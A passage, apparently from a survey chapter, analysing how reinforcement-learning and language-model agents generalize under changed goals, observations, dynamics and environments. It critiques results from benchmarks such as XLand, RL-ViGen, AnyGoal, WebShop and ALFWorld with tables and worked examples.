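According to Jeen, forward-backward agents reached about 80% of the performance of leading methods trained fully on each simulated control task. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) reports a similar figure for a simulated humanoid, 73.4% of the performance of the best specialized algorithms. That figure is an average over three kinds of task: maximizing a reward, reaching a pose and following a recorded motion. *BFM-Zero* (2025) applied the approach to a physical humanoid, the Unitree G1. Without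 retraining, one model responded to rewards for walking speed, wrist height and crouching. Adding two rewards together produced combined behavior, such as walking backward with raised arms. The trials on the physical robot covered a few selected tasks and were mainly qualitative.

These agents can fail by misidentifying the goal or by pursuing it badly, and their design lets researchers test for each failure separately. Jeen added noise to a simulated walker's observations. The agent misidentified the task when the noise affected only the part that infers it. When the noise affected only the parts that choose and evaluate actions, the agent identified the task correctly but misjudged its own state.

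### Held-out tasks in XLand

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) trained agents on a far wider range of goals in XLand, a simulated 3D world that generates landscapes and multiplayer games. Each generation of agents learned partly from the best agent of the previous one. The final agents failed completely on only a small percentage of held-out tasks, which were also impossible for humans. With further training, they could also quickly learn harder unfamiliar tasks.

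The researchers normalized the score on each task and reported percentiles of these scores. Percentiles are better than a plain average, in which high scores on easy tasks can hide a group of tasks on which the agent fails. The scores show broad competence, but they don't isolate how well an agent follows a new goal in a familiar place, because a held-out task can combine a new game with a new landscape, and other players also affect the result.

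### When the agent must find the goal itself

Hidden goals are harder to test fairly because part of any drop in performance comes from searching for the goal. We can estimate how much searching an agent with successor features needs. To learn two unknown reward weights, it needs rewards from at least two informative states, and to learn a hundred, it may need rewards from a hundred. If reaching either end of the corridor stops the episode, the agent can learn only one weight per episode.

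*Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) studies how a pretrained agent can transfer to a new reward while it acts. Agents with memory, such as RL², can also infer the goal from the rewards they have received. Jeen notes that they usually need many episodes to do so, while a zero-shot test allows only one. Reports of hidden-goal experiments should therefore include the number of episodes the agent gets and its return in each.

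### Scoring the goal and the skill separately

A study should first state how the agent receives its goal, whether through an instruction, labeled examples, a visible object or only the reward. It should then score each goal separately. Suppose half of the instructions send the agent to the left end and half to the right end. An agent that always goes right and an agent that picks an end at random both succeed 50% of the time overall. Scored separately, the first agent succeeds on 100% of the "right" instructions and 0% of the "left" ones, while the second succeeds on 50% of each.

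A good way to test whether an agent uses its instructions is to start it several times in the same state, give it a different goal each time, and record which goal it reaches. If changing the instruction doesn't change the agent's behavior, the agent isn't using it. Each goal also needs its own reference policy.

In a broken-cue test, the experimenter should record what happened in every failed episode. These two invented agents have the same average return in 100 CoinRun levels with a moved coin:

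| | Gets the coin | Reaches the end without it | Dies or gets stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 55 | 40 | 5 |
| Agent B | 55 | 5 | 40 |

Agent B needs practice with obstacles. Agent A already handles them well but needs practice on levels where the coin is not at the right-hand end. The experimenter can then erase the coin from the image and count how often each agent still passes through the coin's location. If agent A still does so in 55 levels, the coin had no measurable effect on its success rate, and it reached the coin by accident in its 55 original successes.

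## Studies that change several parts separately

Most of the experiments so far concentrate on one kind of change, and they use different games, agents and measures, so their performance losses can't be compared. If generalization were a single ability, the method that works best with new images would also work best with new dynamics. Testing this requires a study that changes several parts of one environment, one at a time, and evaluates the same methods on each change.

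### Five parts of a single step

Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, start from one step of interaction. The environment is in state s, the agent receives observation o and takes action a, and the environment moves to state s′ and gives reward r. The probability of all five together is a product of five factors:

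p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′)

The last two factors leave out o because an image affects what happens next only through the action. The first factor matters separately only at the start of an episode, since the fourth factor produces every later state.

Four of the factors correspond to the starting states, observations, dynamics and reward in the classification by Kirk and colleagues. The middle one, which Wibowo and colleagues call *policy implementation*, covers changes in how the agent's hardware or software uses a trained network to produce actions, such as rounding the network's numbers to save memory. Neither ordinary learning nor variation under a fixed rule counts as a shift. If obstacles have always moved one cell per step, their movement is part of the dynamics, and a shift occurs only when they begin to follow a different rule.

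### One gridworld, five changes

Wibowo and colleagues tested all five in a 30-by-30 grid with ten obstacles and one target. The agent can move in four directions or stay put, and it sees only a small square of cells around itself. They trained three standard algorithms, DQN, A2C and PPO, for 400 episodes each. After episode 250, they changed one part of the setup and continued training. The table gives the average success rate over the remaining 150 episodes, from five runs per condition.

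| Part changed | What happened after episode 250 | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Shortly before the change) | | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Starting state | Episodes began on the right side of the grid, not at the bottom | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Observation | The agent's view slid by one cell along both axes | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Policy implementation | The program rounded the network's action scores | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
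| Dynamics | The obstacles moved one cell per step | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| Reward | The sizes of the rewards and penalties changed | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.68 |

PPO did best and DQN worst with the displaced view, but their order reversed with moving obstacles. A2C did best when the starting side changed. An experimenter who had tested only one of these changes would therefore have recommended a different algorithm depending on the change.

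Wibowo and colleagues also combine several measures, including the final success rate and the time to recover, into one score between 0 and 1. The three rankings just described stay the same under this score, but for policy implementation PPO moves from last place to first, at 0.78 against 0.76 for DQN and 0.74 for A2C. The score also counts success before the change. DQN averaged only 0.44 with the displaced view, but the formula raises this component to 0.64 because DQN had done so well beforehand.

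PPO's success rate rose slightly after the view moved, but only because PPO was still learning. All three algorithms did worse after every change than in a control run with no change. For DQN, the published averages imply a success rate of about 0.99 in the control run over the same 150 episodes.

The agents kept training after the change, so this was not a zero-shot test, and the table mostly shows how quickly they relearned. Wibowo and colleagues also report an "immediate impact", the difference between the last success rate before the change and the first one after it. But each success rate is an average over the preceding 50 episodes, so a single new episode can move it by at most 0.02. DQN's figure for the new starting side is exactly −0.020, so all five runs failed their first episode there. One new episode from each of five runs is too little data to compare algorithms. The same averaging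 also mixes episodes from before the change into the table's figures, where they make up about a sixth of the weight.

Comparisons down a column are less reliable than comparisons along a row, where all three algorithms faced the same difficulty. The displaced view loses no information, because cells that slide off one edge reappear at the opposite edge, so the best attainable success rate is unchanged. Moving obstacles may make the grid harder to cross for any agent, and the study trained no reference agents with moving obstacles from the start. Even within a row, many of the differences are small compared with the wide variation between runs. The firmest result is that the order of DQN and PPO reverses between the observation row and the dynamics row, since they differ by more than 0.3 in both.

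The reward row provides little evidence about new goals, because the agent still had to reach the same target. The reward for reaching it and the penalty for hitting an obstacle both fell from 10 to 1, while the penalty for a move rose from 0.0001 to 0.1. The penalty for hitting an obstacle therefore fell from 100,000 times the penalty for a move to 10 times, which could make an agent more careless.

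### Equal noise is not equal difficulty

Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Gymnasium*, built a benchmark of more than 60 tasks in which researchers can disturb an agent's observations, its actions or the environment itself. In one experiment, PPO learned to control HalfCheetah, the simulated running robot, without any disturbance. The test then added random noise to either the observations or the actions. Wibowo and colleagues collected the returns, which were 5,751 without noise and much lower with it:

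| Noise in the test | Standard deviation 0.10 | Standard deviation 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Added to observations | 901 | 616 |
| Added to actions | 3,790 | 3,072 |

At a noise level of 0.10, the agent lost 84% of its return when the noise was added to its observations and 34% when it was added to its actions. Wibowo and colleagues count action noise as a change in dynamics, because the same command no longer has the same effect. These losses don't show that the agent handles new dynamics better than new observations, because the two noises have different units. HalfCheetah's actions are motor commands between −1 and 1, so 0.10 is a twentieth of their range. Its observations include joint angles and speeds, and an error of 0.10 can be large for an angle but trivial for a high speed.

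The network can also amplify observation noise, which harms a memoryless agent only by changing its actions. If the motor command changes by 5 for each unit of change in a joint angle, an error of 0.10 in the angle becomes an error of 0.50 in the command. Observation noise of 0.10 would then disturb the motors five times as much as action noise of 0.10.

A fairer comparison would be to train a reference policy under each kind of noise and measure how far the original agent falls short of it. Gu and colleagues ran tests of this type, with noise in both training and testing. Performance dropped faster when the agent had trained without noise, so some of the loss was avoidable.

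The experiment with noisy rewards isn't comparable with either of these, because it compares differently trained policies in the same test, whereas the table shows one trained policy in different tests. The noise was present only in training, and the resulting agents earned 6,812 and 6,351, more than the 5,751 of the agent trained without noise. Adding reward noise to the test would not be informative, because PPO's trained policy doesn't receive the reward as an input and noise that averages zero doesn't change the expected return. Such noise doesn't change the best behavior either, so it makes the training data less reliable but doesn't create a new task.

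### New colors and new camera positions

The ranking of methods can also reverse between two visual changes. In *RL-ViGen*, Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained several methods in one fixed scene per task and tested them zero-shot in altered scenes. In one set of tasks, a simulated robot hand opens a door, swings a hammer or turns a pen. The table gives success rates in percent at the benchmark's hard setting.

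| Method | Training | New colors | Moving video background | New camera view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIE-G | 86 | 60 | 56 | 16 |
| SGQN | 89 | 32 | 32 | 51 |
| SRM | 67 | 37 | 34 | 13 |
| SVEA | 51 | 23 | 20 | 10 |
| VRL3 | 90 | 0 | 1 | 22 |

PIE-G, which processes images with a network pretrained on a large collection of photographs, lost about 30% of its success with new colors and 81% with a new camera view. SGQN, which trains the agent to rely on the pixels that matter most for its decisions, lost 64% with new colors and 43% with a new camera view. Yuan and colleagues suggest that SGQN's training makes the agent more sensitive to the shapes and relative positions of objects, which would help when the camera view changes. They didn't test this explanation separately.

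The percentages are approximate because Wibowo and colleagues estimated the training scores by averaging points read off the last tenth of the published learning curves. The training and test scores therefore don't come from matched evaluations. The reversal doesn't depend on those estimates, because PIE-G beat SGQN 60 to 32 with new colors and lost 16 to 51 with a new camera view. But "hard" isn't defined the same way across the columns, so the table can't show that camera changes are harder than color changes in general.

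Some of RL-ViGen's other tests mix several kinds of change. In its driving simulator, agents trained on highways and then drove in heavy rain at sunset on narrow roads, in tunnels and around roundabouts. SVEA scored 98 under mild weather changes, slightly above its training score of about 90, but only 3.3 on the new roads. The road layout is the likely cause, although the rain may have contributed. Another test replaced a robot arm with a different model, which changes both how the arm looks and how it moves. All seven methods lost 75% to 84% of their return, and it is unclear from the scores how much each change contributed.

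### A new goal can expose a failure to predict the dynamics

Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, examine which part of the agent fails, whereas the studies above identify which part of the environment changed. Their agents plan with a world model, a network that predicts what will follow an action. The models learn from recordings of one task and are then tested on other tasks in the same environment, with the same physics. For example, the training task Push-T requires the agent to push a T-shaped block into a target position, while the new task Avoid-T requires it to reach a corner without touching the block.

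A model that has learned what actions do should still work when the goal changes, but a model can fit recordings of skilled behavior without learning this. Suppose all the recordings from the five-cell corridor show an agent pressing "right". A model that predicts "the agent moves one cell to the right" whatever the button makes no errors on these recordings. If the goal moves to cell 1 and the planner uses the model to predict the effect of "left", the prediction will be wrong, although the dynamics haven't changed. In Push-T, an expert far from the block nearly always moves toward it, so a model can learn to predict this movement while making little use of the action.

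Nam and colleagues looked for this shortcut by keeping the state fixed and replacing the recorded action with nine alternatives. The model's internal prediction changed less in states where the experts' behavior had been very predictable. This fits the explanation, although a prediction that changes little with the action isn't necessarily wrong.

They also checked that each position, angle and action in the new tasks lies within the range covered in training. Only the combinations are rare. Kirk and colleagues call such a test combinatorial interpolation.

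The researchers trained some models on images and others on the true state to separate perception from prediction. In Push-T, the true state is a list of ten numbers that give the agent's position and the positions and angles of the block and the target. If a model fails with images but succeeds with the true state, the problem is how it represents the images. If it fails with both, it can't predict the dynamics well enough for the new task.

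The table compares two image-based models, LeWorldModel and Sensorimotor World Model, with a model that applies the same type of prediction network to the true state. Each number is the percentage of planning attempts that succeeded.

| Task | Role | LeWorldModel | Sensorimotor | True state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | Training task | 85 | 85 | 93 |
| Avoid-T | New, no contact | 27 | 85 | 100 |
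| Stack-T | New, contact | 46 | 32 | 71 |
| Insert-Peg | Training task | 27 | 70 | 74 |
| Avoid-Peg | New, no contact | 28 | 74 | 92 |
| Extract-Peg | New, contact | 6 | 24 | 17 |
| Cube | Training task | 31 | 73 | 30 |
| Cube-Hop | New, no contact | 7 | 75 | 95 |
| Cube-Diagonal | New, contact | 27 | 52 | 19 |

With the true state, success rose on every new task where the agent only had to move through free space and fell on every new task that required handling an object. Prediction failed most clearly on Extract-Peg. The model had the exact positions of the arm, peg and slot, but its success dropped from 74% to 17% when it had to pull the peg out after learning only from recordings of insertion.

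Avoid-T shows the opposite pattern for LeWorldModel, whose success rate fell from 85% to 27% while the true-state model succeeded every time. Familiar positions in a new combination produce an unfamiliar image, which a network can misread. The Sensorimotor model also learns from images but stayed at 85%, so learning from images doesn't always lead to this failure. It shares most of LeWorldModel's design but is also trained to predict which action occurred between two successive images, which probably helps its internal representation retain the effects of actions.

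Other models can outscore the true-state model, so subtracting one column from another doesn't give the share of failures due to perception. On Cube, the Sensorimotor model succeeded in 73% of attempts and the true-state model in 30%. The planner searches for actions that bring the predicted state close to the goal, and a learned description can suit this search better than a list of physical measurements. Comparing relative increases in prediction error can also mislead. On Stack-T, the true-state model's error was 476 times its error on Push-T, compared with 8 times for LeWorldModel. The true-state model still planned better, and its ratio is so large mainly because its error on Push-T was almost zero.

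Nam and colleagues used the new tasks only for testing, so it is unknown how well a model trained on them would have done. The goals were within reach, because the recorded agent had reached each one in 25 steps and the planner had 50. Tasks with contact may still be harder to plan, since fewer sequences of actions lead to success. That could explain part of the drop on Stack-T, but it is less convincing for Extract-Peg, because the training task also required careful contact.

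AnyGoal changes the goal but not the dynamics, yet some of its failures come from errors in predicting the dynamics and others from errors in reading images. The kind of change in the environment therefore doesn't determine how the agent fails, so an experiment has to identify the change and the type of failure separately.

### Whether a wall's color is part of the state

Researchers don't agree on how to label changes to an environment. Wibowo and colleagues count a new background color as a change in the starting state, while Cherepanov and colleagues, in KAGE-Bench, count it as a change in observation.

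The disagreement comes from what each group includes in the state. In the corridor, we can define the state as the agent's cell alone. Grey and red walls are then two ways of drawing the same state, and repainting them changes p(o | s). We can also define the state as the cell together with the wall color. Repainting the walls then leaves p(o | s) unchanged, but episodes start in "cell 3, red" instead of "cell 3, grey". Both descriptions give the same probabilities for every picture, action and reward, so no experiment in the corridor can rule out either one.

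The choice of what to include in the state also affects other changes. The first column of results below follows Cherepanov and colleagues, whose state contains only what matters for control. The second follows Wibowo and colleagues, whose state contains the whole scene. The third adds the camera angle and the friction to the whole scene.

| Change | State holds what matters for control | State holds the whole scene | State also holds camera angle and friction |
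|---|---|---|---|
| New wall color | Observation | Starting state | Starting state |
| Moving video background | Observation | Dynamics | Dynamics |
| New camera angle | Observation | Observation | Starting state |
| New friction | Dynamics | Dynamics | Starting state |

Kirk and colleagues use a convention much like the one in the last column, which may look artificial. They treat the context as an extra part of the state that stays fixed during an episode. If the context includes everything that can differ between environments, every shift becomes a change in the distribution of starting states. Nam and colleagues instead omit from the state any feature that never varies in training. If a block is always gray in the recordings, their state has no entry for its color.

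A study's conclusions can depend on the convention it uses to classify changes. Wibowo and colleagues classified 11 published experiments and found that none tested a change in observation. One of the 11 gave agents new background colors in Cartpole and a car-racing game, a change that Cherepanov and colleagues would call an observation shift.

In the robot-hand results, a moving video in the background seems to affect the agents much as new colors do. For each of the five methods in the table, the two scores differ by at most four points, while the scores for a new camera view follow a different pattern. Under Wibowo and colleagues' definitions, new colors change the starting state and a moving video changes the dynamics, but the similar scores are easier to explain if both are changes in what the agent sees.

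Another advantage of a state that holds only what matters for control is that the theorem of Cherepanov and colleagues then covers new wall colors and video backgrounds. But what matters for control depends on the task. Wall color is irrelevant if the agent has to reach cell 5 but essential if it has to stop beside a red wall. So an experimenter who changes the goal may have to enlarge the state, and a color change that was an observation shift then becomes a change in the starting state.

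### The mirrored camera

Even when everyone agrees on the state, it may be impossible to tell from the agent's data what changed. In an example from Wibowo and colleagues, an agent starts on the left with probability 0.7, and its camera shows the correct side. Later the agent starts on the left with probability 0.3, and the camera produces a mirror image. The agent sees "left" in 70% of episodes both before and after, so its first observations have the same distribution although two parts of the environment have changed. Someone who records the true side along with the image would notice the change, because the agent used to be on the left and see "left" in 70% of episodes, and now this never happens.

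Wibowo and colleagues point out that the agent's mirrored movements can reveal the change once it acts. They show the agent that something has changed, but they don't always identify the part. In the five-cell corridor, suppose the agent starts in cell 3 and compare two changes:

- The camera shows a mirror image. The controls are normal and the goal is in cell 5.
- The camera is normal. The controls are reversed and the goal is in cell 1.

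In the first corridor, pressing "right" moves the agent to cell 4, but the mirrored picture shows it in cell 2. In the second, pressing "right" moves the agent to cell 2, and the picture shows it there. Another press takes the agent to the goal, which is in cell 5 of the first corridor and cell 1 of the second, and both pictures show the agent in cell 1. The first corridor has an observation shift, and the second has both a dynamics shift and a reward shift. Because every sequence of presses produces the same pictures and rewards in both, the agent could never tell them apart from experience, although a person looking into the corridor could do so immediately.

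### What remains of the three-way split

Whether a change counts as a shift in observations, dynamics or rewards depends on what the experimenter includes in the state. The split is still useful for designing tests, because once the state is defined, an experimenter can change one factor and hold the others fixed. A paper that reports a "dynamics shift" should therefore list what its state includes and say exactly what changed, since the label could mean lower friction or a video playing behind a robot.

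The labels are much less useful for prediction. PIE-G and SGQN ranked in opposite orders under two visual changes, so a good result with new colors doesn't establish that an agent can handle new images in general. An agent's failures also aren't enough to identify which label applies, as the mirrored camera and the AnyGoal tasks show in different ways.

Other quantities don't depend on the labels. In the two corridors above, any policy that acts only on the pictures and rewards earns the same return in both. For example, an agent that always presses "right" reaches the goal in two moves in each. The best attainable return for an agent with those inputs is therefore also the same, and so is any given agent's shortfall from it. Two research groups that disagree about whether wall color belongs to the state can still agree on how much return an agent lost when the walls turned red, and on how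 much of that loss a better policy could have avoided.

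## Language-model agents in environments they were not trained in

A language model is a neural network that continues text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers pretrain it on a large collection of text and then train it further, often with reinforcement learning, to answer questions or carry out tasks. When a program passes the model's output to an environment and returns the result to the model, the model acts as a policy and can face new observations, dynamics and goals like any other agent.

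The five-cell corridor can be written as a text game. The prompt begins with "Reach cell 5", a message reads "You are in cell 3", and the model replies "right". The first line is an instruction that gives the goal, the message is the observation, and the reply is the action. Some models also receive images. The prompt usually contains the episode's full history, so the agent has memory and can adapt without any change to its weights.

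Many actions are calls to tools. In *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) give models a simulated computer with three tools, which run terminal commands, edit files and end the task. We assumed earlier that all environments share one set of actions. For a language model, that set is every possible text, and environments differ in what each text does. For example, a search for red shoes brings up products in an online shop but has no effect in a simulated kitchen. New tool names are therefore formally a change in dynamics, although an engineer would call them a new interface.

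Instructions can also reveal a change that would otherwise be hidden. If the prompt states which way "right" moves the agent, a single policy that follows this rule is optimal with both normal and reversed controls.

### What "unseen" means after pretraining

A zero-shot test requires the experimenter to know which environments the agent trained in. A language model's pretraining data include much of the public web, which may contain an environment's source code, solutions to its tasks or advice on how to win. In papers on language-model agents, "unseen" therefore tends to mean that an environment was not used in the final stage of training. Two popular test environments, the simulated household ALFWorld and the simulated shop WebShop, date from 2020 and 2022, well before the models that researchers now test in them.

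Even brief earlier exposure to a test environment can change an agent's result there. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, prepared two versions of the language model Llama-3.1-8B. One had a short round of reinforcement learning in WebShop. The other learned from recorded episodes in WebShop, ALFWorld and SciWorld, a simulated laboratory. Both then trained in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The first version's success rate in WebShop fell from 34.4% to 15.0%, while the second's fell only from 38.3% to 34.0%. The recorded WebShop episodes were the model's own attempts, including failures, so the agent did not need correct solutions to benefit.

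The effect was the opposite in Sokoban, which the recordings didn't include. After training in WebShop, the first version's success rate in Sokoban barely changed, from 12.5% to 12.8%, while the second's fell from 14.1% to 9.0%. Pretraining may protect some skills and weaken others in the same way, but experimenters usually can't inspect the pretraining data to find out.

An agent with internet access can also look up answers during the test. Cheng and colleagues reworded their test problems to prevent this and read a sample of the agents' transcripts. Researchers can also keep the test environments secret or use rules that contradict what a model probably read in pretraining.

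### Changed rules and changed appearance

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) tested new rules and new appearances separately, using the model Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on two tasks.

In the card game GeneralPoints, the agent gets four cards and must write an equation that uses each value once and equals 24. During training, jacks, queens and kings all count as 10. In the rule test, they count as 11, 12 and 13. For example, with a king, a 7, a 5 and a 2, the training rule allows 10 + 7 + 5 + 2 = 24. Under the test rule this sum is 27, so the agent needs another equation, such as 13 × 2 − (7 − 5) = 24. In the navigation task, V-IRL, the agent follows written directions through real city streets. It trains with compass commands such as "north" and then has to use relative ones such as "slightly left". The prompt states the current rule in both tasks.

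In the appearance tests, the agent trains on black cards and then sees red ones, or trains on routes in New York and then navigates in other cities.

Chu and colleagues compared two training methods, using the same partly trained model and the same amount of compute for each. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example answers token by token. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answer, a checking program returns a reward and a message, and the model can try again with its earlier attempts in the prompt. The table gives the test results in percent, which for new commands means the percentage of steps that were correct.

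| Test | Before | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| New card values, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| New card values, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| New commands, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| New commands, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Red cards | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| New cities | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

Reinforcement learning improved all six results and SFT worsened all six, but the size of the advantage varies a lot. With new card values, the better agents still failed about 85% of the time. The gain from reinforcement learning also depended on repeated attempts. In a separate experiment with the text version, it raised success under the new rule by 5.99 points with ten checks per problem, but by only 0.48 points with one.

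The red cards are the cleanest test because suit color doesn't affect the answer. But a higher score on them doesn't show that the agent ignores color, since it may have become better at reading all cards. Chu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made the model recognize cards more accurately, while SFT made it less accurate. New cities change the routes as well as the scenery. The three scores in that row exactly match 3, 2 and 14 successes out of 18, so the number of test routes may be small.

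The new rules may not be new to the model either. Counting a king as 13 is a common convention that probably appears many times in pretraining data, as does counting it as 10. The rule test therefore shows whether an agent can switch away from the rule it practiced, not whether it can learn an unfamiliar one.

The contrast in the paper's title is also too simple, because reinforcement learning needed supervised fine-tuning (SFT) first. Without it, the model's answers were so long and unstructured that every run failed. But after too much SFT, reinforcement learning could not restore performance under the new rule.

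### Whether the method or the data made the difference

After SFT, the navigation agent chose the correct relative direction only 1.3% of the time, which is probably worse than guessing. It may still have been able to find the way but answered with compass directions. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, devised a test for this kind of failure. They trained models to play Sokoban with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right", then gave them prompts that renamed the commands, for example as the numbers 1 to 4. In a "fake" version, the prompt listed the new names but the game accepted only the old ones. An agent that has lost the ability to play fails both versions, while one that ignores the new names succeeds only in the fake version.

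These are the success rates for Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. The column for new names shows the average success rate across three sets of names.

| Training | Old names | New names | Fake version | Larger grid, two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 0.98 | 0 | 0.93 | 0.19 |
| SFT on answers, varied names | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.09 |
| SFT on worked reasoning, varied names | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.40 |
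| Reinforcement learning | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.10 |

The first agent could still solve the puzzles but ignored the new names. The names had never changed in training, so it could succeed without reading them. Training with random words as command names fixed this, much as training on several background colors helped the agents in KAGE-Bench. Random names did not improve performance on harder puzzles, but including worked reasoning in the examples did.

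Lin and colleagues conclude that SFT with suitable data can match or beat reinforcement learning, but their comparison favors SFT in several ways. The worked reasoning came from another model that had already trained on the same tasks with reinforcement learning. No reinforcement-learning agent in the comparison practiced with varied names. The researchers also chose the checkpoints by their average score on the tests. The Llama agent trained with reinforcement learning solved only 43% of the original puzzles, compared with 99% for the best SFT agent, so it had not learned the task well. Still, the results show that copying examples doesn't always make a model ignore new instructions.

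In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) challenge the conclusion on other grounds. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning task. Reinforcement learning raised the average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct answer per problem did worse, but reinforcement learning had used eight attempts per problem. SFT did as well as reinforcement learning when it used the same total number of attempts, about 138,000 including wrong ones. It did better still when 90% of the answers came from the model trained with reinforcement learning and 10% from a larger model. As in the study by Lin and colleagues, the best SFT data depended on earlier reinforcement learning.

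One of their results suggests that part of the original difference came from the format of the answers. After SFT on the larger model's answers, the trained model scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten choices per question. Guessing would earn about 10%, so the scoring program probably failed to find an answer in most replies. These tasks are also not interactive, so they don't test how well either method generalizes to new dynamics. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) likewise looks for an explanation in the data, and proposes filtering the training examples to narrow the gap in models that process images.

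### Training in one environment and testing in five

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, studied larger changes. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, each in one of five text environments, and tested each agent in all five. In WebShop the agent buys products, in SearchQA it answers questions with a search engine, in TextCraft it crafts items as in Minecraft, in ALFWorld it does household tasks, and in BabyAI it moves through a grid world. The table gives the 7B model's scores out of 100.

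| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of them | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

Agents improved greatly in the environments they were trained in but only slightly in others. Training the 3B model in WebShop added 72.6 points there and an average of 6.3 points in the other four environments. Averaged across all training environments, the gain in other environments was 3.3 points for the 3B model and 3.4 for the 7B model.

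Even the small average gain for the 7B model comes mostly from one test environment. Training elsewhere raised its score by an average of 10.6 points in BabyAI but only 1.7 in the other four environments. Training in BabyAI itself, which can serve as the reference policy, adds 21.8 points, so training elsewhere achieves about half of that gain. The share is about 7% in WebShop and zero in SearchQA and ALFWorld.

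Transfer was much better between tasks in the same environment. Training the 7B model only on the easier WebShop tasks raised its score on the harder ones from 17.4 to 77.5. The easier and harder tasks shared the same interface, background knowledge and rules.

### Why the cause of a drop is unclear

Training the 7B model in BabyAI cut its WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. Xi and colleagues attribute the drop to a difference in interface. BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step, and they found that the agent came to depend on this list, which WebShop doesn't provide.

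Other parts of the same data fit this explanation poorly. TextCraft and ALFWorld don't list valid actions either, yet the same agent improved in both. The 3B model also trained with BabyAI's lists, and its WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4. Its ALFWorld score fell from 13.2 to 4.5, while the 7B model's rose slightly. If dependence on the list were the whole cause, the two models' scores should have changed in the same direction in each environment.

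The experiment can't settle the matter because BabyAI and WebShop differ in many ways at once:

| | BabyAI | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | Movement commands, valid actions listed | "Search" and "click", no list |
| Observations | Unstructured text | Structured text |
| Background knowledge | Not needed | Needed |
| Task | Move through a grid and handle objects | Find a product that fits a request |

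Any of these differences, or a combination of them, could lower the score. The agents' mistakes don't show the cause either. Xi and colleagues had another language model sort the failures into eight types. In WebShop, contradictory or forgetful behavior made up 4.3% of failures for agents trained there and 21.9% for agents trained elsewhere. But an agent might lose track of its earlier steps because the pages are long, the products are unfamiliar or the commands are new.

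A controlled experiment would train two agents in BabyAI, one with the list of valid actions and one without, and test both in WebShop. If only the agent trained with the list got worse, the interface would be the cause. A second pair could train in the same grid with WebShop-style commands.

The drop in WebShop was also easy to reverse. After further training in WebShop, the BabyAI agent scored 83.6 there, close to the 86.5 of an agent trained only in WebShop, and it kept its skill in BabyAI. Training in BabyAI had therefore changed the agent's behavior in WebShop without much reducing its ability to learn the task.

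Cheng and colleagues trained language models on general reading tasks in a simulated computer with three tools. They stored the background material in files so that the models had to use the computer. The trained models then did better in mathematics, science and software engineering with the same tools. They also improved when they answered without tools, so they had learned more than how to operate the interface.

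### Which training environments transfer best

In their other tests, Liu and colleagues trained Llama agents in one of four environments and tested them in the other three. The results were less favorable than those of Xi and colleagues. The table gives success rates in percent for the agents that had first learned from recorded episodes.

| Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld | Average change elsewhere |
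|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of them | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 | |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2 | −2.2 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 13.0 | −3.7 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 | −4.7 |
| ALFWorld | 82.5 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 | −6.7 |

All twelve scores in other environments are below the starting point, so "transfers best" here means "lowers scores the least". The two studies used different models, preparation and environments, and any of these differences could explain why one found small gains and the other found losses.

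Realism didn't predict the ranking. Training in Sokoban, an abstract puzzle, lowered the agents' performance in SciWorld less than training in the more realistic ALFWorld. Liu and colleagues point to the amount of text in each state and the difficulty of planning. ALFWorld's states average 1,572 characters, while those of the other three environments average between 2,851 and 3,114. They measured planning difficulty by the average number of steps in an episode, counting each failed episode as 50 steps. The average was 33.9 for WebShop and between 42.0 and 44.0 for the other three. With only four environments, many other features could fit the ranking equally well, and the researchers call this evidence indicative rather than conclusive.

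The ALFWorld agents had also learned the most, and agents that change more may forget more. Liu and colleagues checked this by training the Sokoban agents for twice as long, which raised their gain to 68.4 points, above the ALFWorld agents' 60.6. Their average loss in other environments grew from 3.7 to 4.7 points but was still smaller than the ALFWorld agents' 6.7. The amount of learning therefore explains part of the difference, but probably not all of it.

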